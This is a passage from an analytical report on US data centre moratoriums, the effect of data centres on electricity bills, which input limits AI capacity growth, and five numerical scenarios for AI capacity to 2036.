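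Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Abbott, takes office on 19 January. She has promised a moratorium on new approvals until the legislature passes protections for residents. The session ends on 31 May, but she and the state Senate, which Republicans still control, may need longer to agree. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites a count of about 25 GW under construction in Texas, 4.6 GW with permits and 90 GW at earlier stages. An investor who supports her plans says she would leave permitted projects alone. In that case the moratorium would mainly affect the 90 GW, much of which developers would not have built anyway.

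The incoming governors of Georgia and Ohio have also promised pauses, and New York, Pennsylvania and Oregon acted during the summer. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. It says most candidates wanted a pause only until new rules were ready.

### Federal proposals in both directions

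On 17 November a group of leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already introduced bills to impose one. According to *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), an opinion piece against the idea, the freeze would cover AI sites above 20 MW with dense or liquid-cooled servers, and any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It would last until Congress passed laws that, among other things, gave communities a veto and kept data centres from raising electricity bills.

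Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, also wants a national moratorium and has co-sponsored a bill requiring data centres to have their own power source. President Trump could veto either bill. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes if every senator votes. A moratorium is therefore unlikely before a new president takes office in January 2029.

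A compromise bill is slightly more likely to pass. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would speed up approvals for power plants and transmission lines, and make large data centres pay more of the cost of grid upgrades. Trump supports it, but some Democrats object that it would encourage construction. After the election, the investment firm TD Cowen cut its estimate of the bill's chances from 40% to 25%, according to The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers*.

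The Trump administration is also promoting data centres on federal land, partly to get around state and local opposition. At least a dozen Democrats have proposed or endorsed bills to forbid this. Building on federal land may exempt a developer from local zoning, but the site still needs electricity, so a pause on grid connections could stop it.

### Whether data centres raise electricity bills

In a *Nature Energy* study of four US grids, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimate that data centres raised the wholesale prices utilities pay generators in 2025 by nearly 20% in California's southern Bay Area and almost 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth. They found no significant change in New York, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026). Wholesale costs make up 30% to 50% of a household bill, so a 20% rise would add 6%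 to 10% if utilities passed it on in full (own arithmetic).

The study also covers who pays for new infrastructure. Data centres were responsible for $8.25 billion of costs in 2025 and paid $3.12 billion, or 38%. Households were responsible for just under $3.5 billion, but utilities billed them more than $16 billion. The formulas that divide these costs rely on past consumption, which a data centre lacks until it opens.

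By contrast, the IEA and several US studies find no clear general link between data centre growth and electricity prices. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that states with growing demand generally had lower prices between 2019 and 2024. In North Dakota, demand rose by almost 40% while inflation-adjusted prices fell by about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to iDNES.cz's *V posledních několika měsících Američané s hrůzou sledovali rostoucí účty za elektřinu*. A working paper from Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania covers 42 utilities from 2020 to 2025. It attributes about 4% of the rise in household prices and about 15% of the rise in industrial prices to new data centres, according to Market Business News' *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*.

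Both sets of findings can be right, because the effect depends on spare capacity and on who pays. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $10 billion a year and sells 100 TWh, so its customers pay $100 per MWh towards those costs. A new data centre then buys 10 TWh (own arithmetic):

- If the grid has room, the same $10 billion is spread over 110 TWh and the charge falls to $91.
- If the grid needs new equipment costing $2 billion a year and all customers share the cost, the charge rises to $109.
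- If the data centre pays the extra $2 billion itself, other customers pay no more than before.

The Cornell study found large increases on grids that were already stretched, while statewide comparisons average those places with others that had spare capacity. Most of the state data also end in 2024, before the recent surge in construction. Developers prefer states with cheap, plentiful power, which makes data centres look less harmful in a simple comparison. Even an industry-commissioned report, summarised in Data Center Coalition's *New Report Finds No Evidence Data Centers are Driving Higher Residential Electricity* (2026), found that data centres caused about half of the recent increase in PJM's capacity prices, the payments power plants receive for being available at peak demand.

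The industry could afford to settle this grievance, since the unpaid $5.1 billion in the Cornell study is just over 1% of what the five largest technology companies spent in 2025 (own arithmetic). Paying it would remove one reason for opposition, but Brookings also mentions fears about jobs and mistrust of large technology companies, which cheaper electricity would not resolve.

### Turning opposition into gigawatts

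Published estimates look contradictory because they measure different stages between a rule and its effect. *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval* (Doan, Ford and Eckhouse) quotes GLJ Research on Texas. *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes an audit in which the research firm SemiAnalysis checked moratoriums against individual projects.

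| Source | Capacity | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanview | 158.6 GW | everything planned in the nine states |
| GLJ Research | about 13 GW | capacity immediately exposed in Texas |
| Rystad Energy | about 3 GW, or over 10 GW if pauses last another year | capacity that renewed pauses would delay, mostly in Texas |
| SemiAnalysis | 2.3 GW | capacity that moratoriums had delayed before the election, excluding the Texas permit pause |
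| Cleanview | 1.6–1.9 GW or more | projects that the local votes directly affect |

An estimate of these limits should start from the capacity that developers would probably have finished without them, since most announced projects would fail anyway. Rystad Energy expects 121 GW, or 40%, of the 300 GW announced for 2027–2030 to open. That 121 GW is more than double this report's own tally of 56 GW, so the calculation below uses Rystad's percentages but not its gigawatts.

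lost capacity = expected capacity in affected places × share that still needs approval × share of this cancelled or delayed past 2030

The estimates start from the 42 GW of new US AI capacity in the earlier tally. Rystad Energy finds that 16% of the capacity it expects still needs approval. The exposed share is therefore 16% in the first case and an assumed 50% in the others, to allow for new rules that force developers to renegotiate later projects. The shares of exposed capacity cancelled or delayed beyond 2030 are this report's judgements. The rest either moves to another state in time or opens late but before the end of 2030.

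| Case | Affected capacity | Needs approval | Cancelled or delayed past 2030 | Lost by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses end in 2027 | 17 GW (41%) | 16% | 25% | 0.7 GW |
| Long pauses, and strict rules in more states | 25 GW (59%) | 50% | 50% | 6 GW |
| Pauses in nearly every large market | 38 GW (90%) | 50% | 80% | 15 GW |

Without these losses, the world's AI capacity would grow from about 40 GW at the end of 2026 to 120 GW at the end of 2030, or 1.32x a year. The first case leaves that rate unchanged, the second lowers it to 1.30x and the third to 1.27x. Installed AI computing would then grow about 1.78x a year in the second case and 1.74x in the third, instead of 1.8x. These estimates assume that none of the lost capacity is built abroad instead, so they probably overstate the effect on the world total.

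Rystad Energy's longer pause gives a similar result. It would leave the United States with 170 GW of data centre capacity at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW, which would lower the yearly growth multiple by a little over 1% for three years (own arithmetic).

### Whether opposition redirects projects or spreads

Until the election, local opposition had mostly failed to stop construction. US data centre capacity under construction rose 48% between December and June. Projects totalling about 21 GW were planned in areas with a moratorium, but SemiAnalysis expected only three of them to be delayed. Moratoriums rarely revoke existing approvals, and many expire before a project needs its next permit. Others don't cover the project's site. SpaceX, for example, plans to build on land that Brownsville, Texas, had removed from its city limits, so the city's moratorium doesn't apply.

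Developers can also build elsewhere. Candidates who favoured moratoriums lost in Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama. GLJ Research expects Texas projects that have neither power nor permits to go to "Louisiana, Oklahoma or nowhere". Nieboer expects developers to pursue more sites at once as insurance, which would lengthen the grid queues even as building gets harder. Moving still delays a project, because a new site has to start its own grid study.

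The argument that opposition will spread rests on the rapid growth in rules. State bills on data centres and other large users rose from 57 in 2024 to 445 so far in 2026. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Some governments now act before anyone has proposed a project, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026), so a developer can find a moratorium at its second-choice site too. Oklahoma, a likely destination for Texas projects, already had a moratorium proposal in February, according to *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026).

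The ABC poll also suggests that people don't object only to data centres near them, since 72% opposed construction in their own community and 66% opposed it in the country as a whole. On-site power offers developers limited protection from this opposition. About 56 GW of the planned capacity in Cleanview's nine states includes on-site gas plants, which need air permits that a hostile governor could delay.

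Until about 2028, opposition will probably redirect construction more than reduce it, because developers have already started or secured permits for most of the capacity due by then. A site that opens in 2031 needs its approvals around 2027 or 2028, when the new governors and legislatures will be writing their rules. Even if opposition spreads, most of the capacity it blocks would have opened in the early 2030s, after the period these estimates cover.

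## Deciding which limit binds, and checking published forecasts

Electricity, chips, money and permission can all be scarce at once, so finding the binding limit takes a test. Published forecasts disagree partly because they assume different binding limits.

### A test for the binding limit

The computing capacity a country can run is limited by its installed chips or its available power, whichever is smaller. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (Hazy Research, Stanford, 2025) calls a country energy-bound if it has more chips than it can power, and compute-bound if it has more power than its chips can use. A country with chips that need 30 GW but only 20 GW of power can run 20 GW of chips. Another gigawatt of power would let it run another gigawatt of the chips it already has, but adding more chips would not increase its working capacity.

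Reliable totals for both are hard to get, so the test relies on prices and delivery dates:

- How much would buyers pay for one more unit?
- Would paying more bring it sooner?

An input is the binding limit if buyers would pay several times what a unit costs to produce and still have to wait for it. If paying more brings faster delivery, the limit is instead how much developers can spend.

The second answer can differ between one company and the whole industry. A developer can buy another's place in the queue for gas turbines, but then the other developer waits longer. The AI industry as a whole gains only if factories make more turbines or buyers outside AI give some up. The more of an input AI already uses, the less it can take from other buyers. Designers of AI chips can still outbid phone makers for processors, but they already take nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so there is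 almost nobody left to outbid. Turbines are closer to processors, since US data centres account for about 17% of orders.

### What more expensive electricity would cost

One gigawatt used all year is 8.76 million MWh, so doubling the price from $60 to $120 per MWh raises the electricity bill by about $0.5 billion a year. Writing off a $40 billion site over five years costs $8 billion a year, or $9 billion at the current midpoint of $45 billion. The increase in the electricity bill is only about 6% of the yearly write-off.

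Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) uses this comparison to argue that power limits US growth less than most people say. In current frontier data centres, chips cost roughly ten times as much as power, so a company that can afford the chips can also afford expensive electricity. Epoch AI expects power shortages to add "months — but not years" to construction times.

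The article also adds up possible supply. It expects US AI to need 30–80 GW by 2030 and tests a deliberately high figure of 100 GW:

- **Gas.** GE Vernova and Siemens plan to make more than 200 GW of turbines by 2030. The United States provides 20% to 40% of the large makers' revenue, and planners count about 80% of gas capacity as reliable at peak, so American buyers of all kinds might get 32–64 GW of dependable power (own arithmetic).
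- **Solar.** Installing 40 GW a year for five years gives 200 GW, which Epoch AI divides by five to get 40 GW of data centre capacity.
- **Flexible demand.** Epoch AI uses the Duke University estimate of 76 GW.

These add up to well over 100 GW, even though much of the gas would go to other customers. The tally in the electricity section reached only 56 GW for all US data centres, mainly because it allowed 10 GW for flexible connections and about 9 GW for solar power. The disagreement therefore depends less on turbines than on how soon utilities offer flexible contracts and how much solar power counts towards meeting peak demand. Epoch AI acknowledges that it is hard to know how flexible demand would work at a scale near 100 GW.

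### What a late connection costs

Critics of this argument can accept every price in it and still object that developers need power by a certain date, and paying more may not get it sooner. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from New York University's Development Research Institute (NYU DRI), says nearly half of the 12 GW of US data centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delays or cancellation. It puts transformer waits at four to five years, compared with the IEA's estimate of two to three.

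In the break-even sum, a one-gigawatt site costs $6.7 billion a year for servers and $1.9 billion for the building, both including a return on the investment. The owner of a finished site without power therefore loses about $8.6 billion in a year, as much as a doubling of electricity prices would add over 16 years (own arithmetic). Spread over six years of full use, the loss equals about $160 per MWh, so a developer should be willing to pay $220 per MWh instead of $60 for power that arrives a year earlier.

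Every power source with a price per MWh in the earlier tally costs less than $220, including new reactors at about $150, so price can't explain why sites wait. A developer that hasn't bought its chips loses only the $1.9 billion for the building, plus the profit it would have made, so it can justify a smaller premium of about $36 per MWh plus that profit. This is one reason developers try to have chips delivered after the power is connected.

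When Epoch AI made its case, it put the time from order to operation at 18–24 months for small gas turbines and 36–48 months for large ones. By November 2026, the average US wait had reached six years.

Construction results are more favourable to Epoch AI. The AI sites the IEA tracks by satellite grew more than eightfold in two years, despite the shortage. Developers found enough rented turbines, fuel cells and strong grid locations to keep growing. Epoch AI's claim seems right for a well-funded developer that can choose among sites. It is harder to defend for the whole industry, because the quickest options are limited and later developers have to use slower ones.

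### Why growth rates alone don't show a shortage

The insurance broker Howden found that power supplied to US data centres has grown by an average of 19% a year since 2000, compared with 2% for grid capacity. Arshad presents this as data centre use growing about ten times faster than the system meant to supply it, but the two rates apply to very different amounts.

Howden says data centres took about 5% of US grid capacity in 2025. EPRI puts total US generating capacity at around 1,300 GW, so 5% is about 65 GW. At 19% growth, data centres need another 12 GW a year, while at 2% growth the grid adds 26 GW a year (own arithmetic). The grid was still adding about twice what data centres needed, although other customers also needed some of the new capacity and solar farms add little at peak. If both rates continued, the yearly growth in data centre demand alone would exceed the grid's yearly addition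 from about 2030.

The 2% rate also doesn't show how fast the United States could build. Epoch AI points out that inflation-adjusted electricity prices have barely changed in 20 years. If buyers had wanted much more power than the country could build, prices should have risen. Low demand therefore explains the slow growth better than an inability to build, but it has left utilities less ready to build now. Rob Gramlich of the consultancy Grid Strategies told Fortune that utilities "got out of practice" during about 25 years of little growth, Arshad reports.

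Howden's estimate that data centres would need 110 GW from outside the grid by 2030 has a similar weakness. That would be up to 58% of their power, which implies total demand of about 190 GW and growth of 24% a year (own arithmetic). The estimate also assumes that data centres stay at 5% of grid capacity, but they could take 8% or 10% if the grid had enough power plants and transmission lines in the right places.

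McKinsey offers a better measure of a shortage because it compares gigawatts with gigawatts in the same year. The United States has roughly 40 GW of spare capacity that operators can call on when needed, and companies have committed to build about 100 GW more. By 2030, 50–75 GW of old plants should retire and demand should grow by about 120 GW:

40 + 100 − (50 to 75) − 120 = a gap of 30 to 55 GW

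The flexible connections and on-site power in the earlier tally add up to 34 GW, enough to cover only the low end of that gap. McKinsey's calculation therefore supports a real shortage in the late 2020s. The calculation is national, so some regions will run short earlier. Several Mid-Atlantic, Gulf and Midwestern states already have little spare capacity left.

### Which limit binds in 2027

To compare the limits, we made our own estimates of how much new AI capacity each would allow worldwide in 2027 if nothing else were scarce. For electricity, we divided the 42 GW that the US tally allows for AI over four years by four, then doubled the result because EPRI assumes half of the world's AI capacity is in the United States.

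| Input | New AI capacity it allows in 2027 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | about 21 GW (11–34) | US tally, doubled for the world |
| Capital spending | 22–26 GW | $1 trillion to $1.163 trillion by four companies, at $45 billion per GW |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 30 GW (26–43) | memory supply estimates |
| Advanced packaging | 39–65 GW | forecast chip shipments |
| Permission | little effect before 2028 | most sites due by then have started or have permits |

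The central memory figure comes from analysts cited by the IEA. They estimate that HBM production can support about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. Cooling and other overhead bring this to about 30 GW of site capacity.

Electricity has the lowest central estimate, but its range overlaps with the range for memory. If the power shortage suddenly ended, annual additions would rise from about 21 GW to around 30 GW, where memory would limit them. Adding the 90 GW that the IEA expects by the end of the decade would take three years at 30 GW a year and 4.3 years at 21 GW. Power shortages would therefore delay the industry by about 15 months, somewhat more than Epoch AI's wording suggests.

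Memory prices confirm that HBM is close to binding. A site that had to earn $10 billion a year from 400,000 chips would lose $25,000 a year for each missing chip, or about $87 for each of the chip's 288 gigabytes of memory (own arithmetic). SK Hynix's profit margin of about 80% means its customers already pay several times the cost of production. Paying more would bring little extra memory before new plants open in 2028.

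High memory prices are also evidence against the view that electricity is the only binding limit. If nearly every buyer had chips it couldn't power, demand for more chips would weaken and memory prices would fall. Some companies have powered sites and still want memory, while others have equipment on order but no date for a grid connection. A change in the supply of either memory or electricity could change which limit binds for the industry as a whole.

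The spending figure is less independent than the others because companies set their budgets around what suppliers can deliver. The four companies also spend some of their money on other things, and the figure leaves out buyers such as SpaceX and Chinese firms. Money will probably become a tighter limit from 2029, and permission could bind in the early 2030s if opposition spreads.

Hazy Research calls China compute-bound because export controls restrict its access to chips while it continues to build power plants. Epoch AI also thinks China lacks good chips more than it lacks power. The two disagree only about the United States, which Hazy Research considers energy-bound.

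### What the published forecasts assume

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 study, applied the same kind of comparison to the largest possible training run. It estimated how many calculations each input would allow by 2030:

- **Electricity:** 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP, if training could draw on several regions.
- **Chips:** 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP.
- **Training data:** 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP.
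- **Delays inside the computer:** 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP. Each training step takes a minimum time, and larger models need more steps in sequence.

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would be feasible. It also concluded that power would probably bind first, followed by chips. Its power estimate started from 30 GW of US AI capacity in 2030. If one company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for a single run, about 8 GW would be available for the run, which would need about 6 GW.

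Epoch AI's 2024 study emphasised power and mostly took the expected growth of data centres as given, though it noted that a company willing to pay for new power stations could get much more power in three to five years. Epoch AI's 2025 article seems to contradict that emphasis because it considers what companies could build if they tried. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also considers continued growth feasible, but lists investor sentiment, regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as plausible reasons the trend could break.

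CSIS's 2025 study *The AI Power Surge* considered three lengths for the generative AI investment boom that began in 2023. In the slowest scenario, the boom ends after two years, like the dot-com boom. In the middle scenario, rapid investment continues for five years, as it did with the personal computer. In the fastest, the boom lasts at least eight years, as the spread of electricity and steel did after 1870, and the power demand of US generative AI grows from 4 GW in 2024 to 84 GW in 2030. CSIS judged that capital markets and chip factories could support this growth, and called electricity the most serious challenge.

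EPRI, working with Epoch AI in 2025, extrapolated AI capacity in four ways from an assumed 10 GW worldwide:

- Installed computing keeps growing at its recent rate, which means 64% more power each year and 120 GW in 2030.
- Chip production grows by 70% a year, giving 140 GW.
- Capital spending keeps growing at 40% a year, giving 100 GW.
- Capital spending grows by only 5% a year, as Bloomberg Intelligence forecast, giving 60 GW.

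EPRI did not model whether anyone could supply the power.

McKinsey has three scenarios to 2035. In the fastest, the industry avoids supply shortages and adoption exceeds expectations. In the slowest, supply limits, regulation and public concern hold growth back. In the middle scenario, present trends continue with moderate bottlenecks. Growth is about 27% a year to 2030 and slower afterwards, partly because owners replace old chips with more efficient ones instead of building new sites. Demand for computing equipment in 2035 is still seven times as high as it is now.

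The table converts each forecast to US AI capacity in 2030, counting power for the whole site.

| Forecast | Unit | Assumed limit | Published result for 2030 | US AI capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | GW, US data centres | electricity, then chips | 90 GW, with 30 GW for AI | 30 GW |
| CSIS, 2025, fastest scenario | GW, US generative AI | electricity | 84 GW | 84 GW |
| EPRI, 2025 | GW, world AI capacity | none | 60–140 GW | 30–70 GW |
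| IEA, 2025, Base Case | TWh, all data centres, world | grids, equipment and chip supply | 945 TWh | about 53 GW |
| IEA, 2026 updates | TWh and GW, all data centres, world | the same, with tighter chip and equipment supply | 950–1,000 TWh, 240 GW | 53–60 GW |
| McKinsey, 2026, middle scenario | GW of computing equipment, US | moderate bottlenecks | 121 GW | about 87 GW |

These conversions are rough and are this report's own. The IEA expects AI-focused sites to use 465 TWh in 2030, or an average of 53 GW. Capacity is about twice average use, which gives 106 GW worldwide and 53 GW for the US half. The higher US figure, 60 GW, is half of the 120 GW implied by the IEA's November outlook. McKinsey equates 84 GW of new computing equipment with 120 GW of total power demand, so its 121 GW becomes about 173 GW. The table assumes half of that is for AI, the same share as in the IEA's world figures.

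The earlier electricity tally implies about 62 GW, if the United States has 20 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2026 and adds 42 GW. This is close to the IEA's figure and well below McKinsey's. McKinsey's figure is higher partly because McKinsey estimates demand and separately finds a gap in power supply.

### The IEA's four cases to 2035

The IEA's cases extend further into the future than most forecasts. Its *Energy demand from AI* describes the assumptions behind the versions published in 2025. The capacity figures below are this report's own calculations, again based on data centres using half their capacity on average.

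| Case | Assumption | Consumption in 2035, all data centres | Approximate capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | faster AI adoption, resilient supply chains, flexible siting and power supply | over 1,700 TWh | 390 GW |
| Base | expected adoption and known bottlenecks | about 1,200 TWh | 270 GW |
| High Efficiency | the same demand for services as in Base, but faster gains in hardware and software | about 970 TWh | 220 GW |
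| Headwinds | slower adoption, local bottlenecks, tight supply chains | about 700 TWh | 160 GW |

The 2026 update hardly changed the Base Case for 2030. The IEA says bottlenecks have made very fast growth before 2030 less likely, but investment in relieving them could produce an even higher case afterwards. Growth could therefore be slow in the late 2020s and faster in the early 2030s.

Recent growth has made the two low cases harder to reach. If consumption kept rising by 17% a year from 485 TWh in 2025, it would pass 700 TWh in 2028 (own arithmetic). The Headwinds case would then require growth to stop at about that point, which a collapse in investment could cause but somewhat slower adoption probably could not. The High Efficiency case's 970 TWh for 2035 is slightly below the 1,000 TWh that the November outlook gives for 2030, so consumption could match it only if efficiency gains cancelled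 all growth in the early 2030s.

### How the older forecasts have done

Epoch AI estimates that the world had 30 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025. If half of that was in the United States, the US had about 15 GW, much more than the older forecasts implied for that date.

| Forecast | Implied for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 6.5 GW of US AI capacity | about 15 GW |
| CSIS, fastest scenario | 6.6 GW | about 15 GW |
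| EPRI | about 6.5 GW | about 15 GW |
| IEA, Base Case | 477 TWh, all data centres, world | 485 TWh |

The implied figures are this report's calculations from each forecast's starting point and average growth rate. The United States could have more than half of the world's AI capacity, in which case the three forecasts in GW missed by even more.

Most of the error seems to come from the starting points. Electricity use at AI-focused sites rose 50% in 2025, so if capacity grew at a similar rate, the world had about 20 GW at the end of 2024 and the United States about 10 GW. CSIS had started from 4 GW. EPRI's figures would require the world total to triple from 10 GW to 30 GW within about a year, which doesn't fit the consumption data. The forecasts were probably too low more because they missed chips that were already running than because they underestimated how fast companies would build.

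Starting from the corrected figure of 30 GW at the end of 2025, EPRI's three faster growth rates give 160 GW to 430 GW worldwide in 2030, instead of 100 GW to 140 GW. Reaching 430 GW would require adding about 80 GW a year on average, far more than the electricity or memory estimates allow for 2027. EPRI's slowest method failed because it relied on a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that AI capital spending would rise from $371 billion in 2025 to $525 billion in 2032. Four companies alone plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026.

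CSIS also looks too optimistic about financing. Its fastest scenario required investing $2.35 trillion to add nearly 84 GW, or about $28 billion per gigawatt. At the current cost of $45 billion per gigawatt, the same capacity would cost about $3.8 trillion (own arithmetic). CSIS may still be right that US capital markets could provide the money, but the buildout would take a much larger share of them.

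The IEA's total for 2025 was close, and the IEA describes the year's growth as in line with its projections. But one year is a weak test, because most of the servers running in 2025 were already installed or on order when the IEA published. In its 2025 report, the IEA projected that electricity use by AI servers would grow by an average of 30% a year to 2030, well below the 50% growth at AI-focused sites in 2025. The categories differ slightly, and growth can slow later, but the gap suggests that the Base Case for AI is more likely to be too low than too high.

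S&P Global's figures have also risen. Its *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) reports that grid power supplied to US data centres, including cryptocurrency mining, rose 25% in 2025 to about 64.4 GW, more than S&P Global had forecast in June 2025. Its forecast for 2030 rose from 134.4 GW in October 2025 to 151.7 GW by June 2026 (S&P Global, 2026). The electricity tally gives about 130 GW if US data centres have 75 GW at the end of 2026 and add 56 GW.

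Some forecasts of how much power AI will need are still hard to meet. In 2025 Anthropic said US AI was on track to require at least 50 GW by 2028. Reaching 50 GW by the end of 2028 from 15 GW at the end of 2025 requires growth of about 1.5x a year, while growth of 1.32x a year would give only about 35 GW (own arithmetic).

Announced projects have a worse record than forecasts. Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of the more than 350 proposals above 100 MW that it tracks in *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). Connection requests overstate demand even more. McKinsey finds that US requests are nine times as large as the new demand it expects by 2030. When AEP Ohio introduced stricter contract terms for large users, its queue shrank from 30 GW to 5.64 GW. Projects that do get built can take years to reach their announced size. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's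 Stargate programme had 0.3 GW operating in April 2026, out of more than 9 GW planned by 2029.

Forecasts with similar totals for 2030 can imply very different growth afterwards. CSIS's fastest scenario grows by 66% a year, while the path based on the IEA's figures grows by 32%. Five more years at those rates would take CSIS's total from 84 GW in 2030 to about 1,060 GW in 2035, and the IEA-based total from 60 GW to about 240 GW (own arithmetic). Peak electricity demand in the whole United States was 745 GW in 2024, so CSIS's growth rate would almost certainly have to fall before 2035.

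## Five scenarios to 2036, with numbers

Each limit on AI could ease soon, last into the 2030s or be replaced by another. The five scenarios below show paths for AI capacity under these possibilities, from about 85 GW by 2036 in the lowest to about 850 GW in the highest. The scenarios group published views, but the paths and all the arithmetic are this report's own.

### The starting point and the growth rates

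All five scenarios start from the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by then would need about 30 GW if they all ran at full power, including cooling and other overhead. Their combined speed was about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). One H100-equivalent is the speed of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

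Both totals include chips that owners had not yet installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running, and they needed about 24 GW. Starting from those figures would lower all five paths by a fifth without changing their order.

| Scenario | Yearly growth of AI capacity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Supply keeps pace | 1.5x to 2031, then 1.2x | measured growth of electricity use at AI-focused sites in 2025 (IEA); later rate assumed |
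| Supply-limited growth | 1.32x to 2030, then 1.15x | IEA's main projection; later rate assumed |
| Investment contraction | 1.32x to 2027, 1.15x in 2028, none in 2029–2031, then 1.25x | IEA to 2027; the rest assumed |
| Blocked and relocated | 1.32x to 2027, 1.28x in 2028, 1.26x to 2030, then 1.12x | IEA to 2027; 2028 assumed; later rates calculated below from assumed losses |
| Efficiency replaces construction | 1.32x to 2027, 1.2x in 2028, 1.1x to 2030, then 1.02x | IEA to 2027; the rest assumed |

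Three of the paths use a yearly gain in performance per watt of 1.35x to 2030, the middle of the IEA's range, and an assumed 1.3x afterwards because the gains are slowing. In the contraction path, the assumed gain is 1.1x from 2029 to 2031, when owners replace few chips, and 1.4x once they start catching up on replacements. In the efficiency path, the assumed gain is 1.45x from 2028.

| Scenario | AI capacity in 2028, 2030 and 2036 | Installed AI computing, as a multiple of 2025 |
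|---|---|---|
| Supply keeps pace | 100, 230 and 850 GW | 8x, 34x and 610x |
| Supply-limited growth | 69, 120 and 280 GW | 6x, 18x and 200x |
| Investment contraction | 60, 60 and 180 GW | 5x, 6x and 110x |
| Blocked and relocated | 67, 110 and 210 GW | 5x, 16x and 150x |
| Efficiency replaces construction | 63, 76 and 85 GW | 6x, 14x and 150x |

The four slower paths differ by only 9 GW in 2028, less than the uncertainty in current estimates of capacity. By 2036 the blocked and efficiency paths have the same amount of compute, although one has two and a half times the capacity of the other.

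### Supply keeps pace

Recent growth looks faster in chip sales than in electricity use. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, with hints of a slowdown that are not statistically significant. If the whole stock grew that fast until 2030, it would need about 650 GW, and the last year's construction would cost over $13 trillion, roughly a tenth of world output. This scenario uses the 50% growth in electricity use at AI-focused sites in 2025 because it reflects only chips that were running.

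Some forecasters expect growth at least this fast. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, cites research by the US institute RAND. It projects that AI data centres will need 68 GW in 2027, almost exactly on this path, and up to 327 GW in 2030, well above it.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario about very rapid AI progress, uses a similar calculation. It multiplies growth of 1.35x a year from better chips by 1.65x from more chips to get about 2.25x a year, which takes the world from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. The forecast has held up so far, since it implies about 22 million at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's figure of 20 million.

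In 2027 companies add about 23 GW, close to the central estimate of what electricity supply allows. They add 34 GW in 2028, which requires memory makers to open their new plants on time and turbine waits to start falling. They add 51 GW in 2029. By then utilities have to offer flexible connections widely, and the pauses that governors promised in 2026 must have ended without spreading to other large states.

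Adding 76 GW in 2030 costs $3.4 trillion, and AI sites have to earn about $2.3 trillion that year to repay what they cost. Growth slows after 2031 because another year of 1.5x growth would cost nearly $8 trillion.

Funding is the weakest part of this scenario. Spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI expects that within a few years, OpenAI and Anthropic will have little of other companies' computing left to take over. For the two to keep quadrupling their own computing, the industry's spending would then have to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks that is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Computing grows more slowly in this scenario, but the scenario still requires AI to become a large part of the economy by 2030.

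The world could probably generate the electricity. The IEA's director, Fatih Birol, expects about 12,000 GW of new generating capacity in the next ten years, up from 5,000 GW in the past ten, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). Running at half capacity on average, 850 GW of AI would use about 3,700 TWh a year, or roughly 9% of the world's electricity in 2036 if total demand grows by 3.5% a year. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* reports that the top of the IEA's 2025 range for data centres was about 4.4% in 2035. Delivering the power is harder, because more than 2,500 GW of power plants, storage and large users are already waiting for grid connections worldwide.

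### Supply-limited growth

The IEA's main projection describes this scenario to 2030. Shortages of memory and grid connections hold back construction in 2027 and 2028, and some of the companies' spending goes to scarcer parts instead of additional sites. New memory plants ease the memory shortage from 2028, but large turbines and transmission lines still arrive slowly. The world adds 29 GW in 2030 and then an average of about 26 GW a year until 2036. Percentage growth slows after 2030 even though construction continues at about the same pace.

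The 1.15x rate after 2030 is close to the 1.16x a year that McKinsey's middle scenario implies for US data centres. The IEA's Base Case is slower, at about 1.09x a year even if AI accounts for all the growth in data centres' electricity use.

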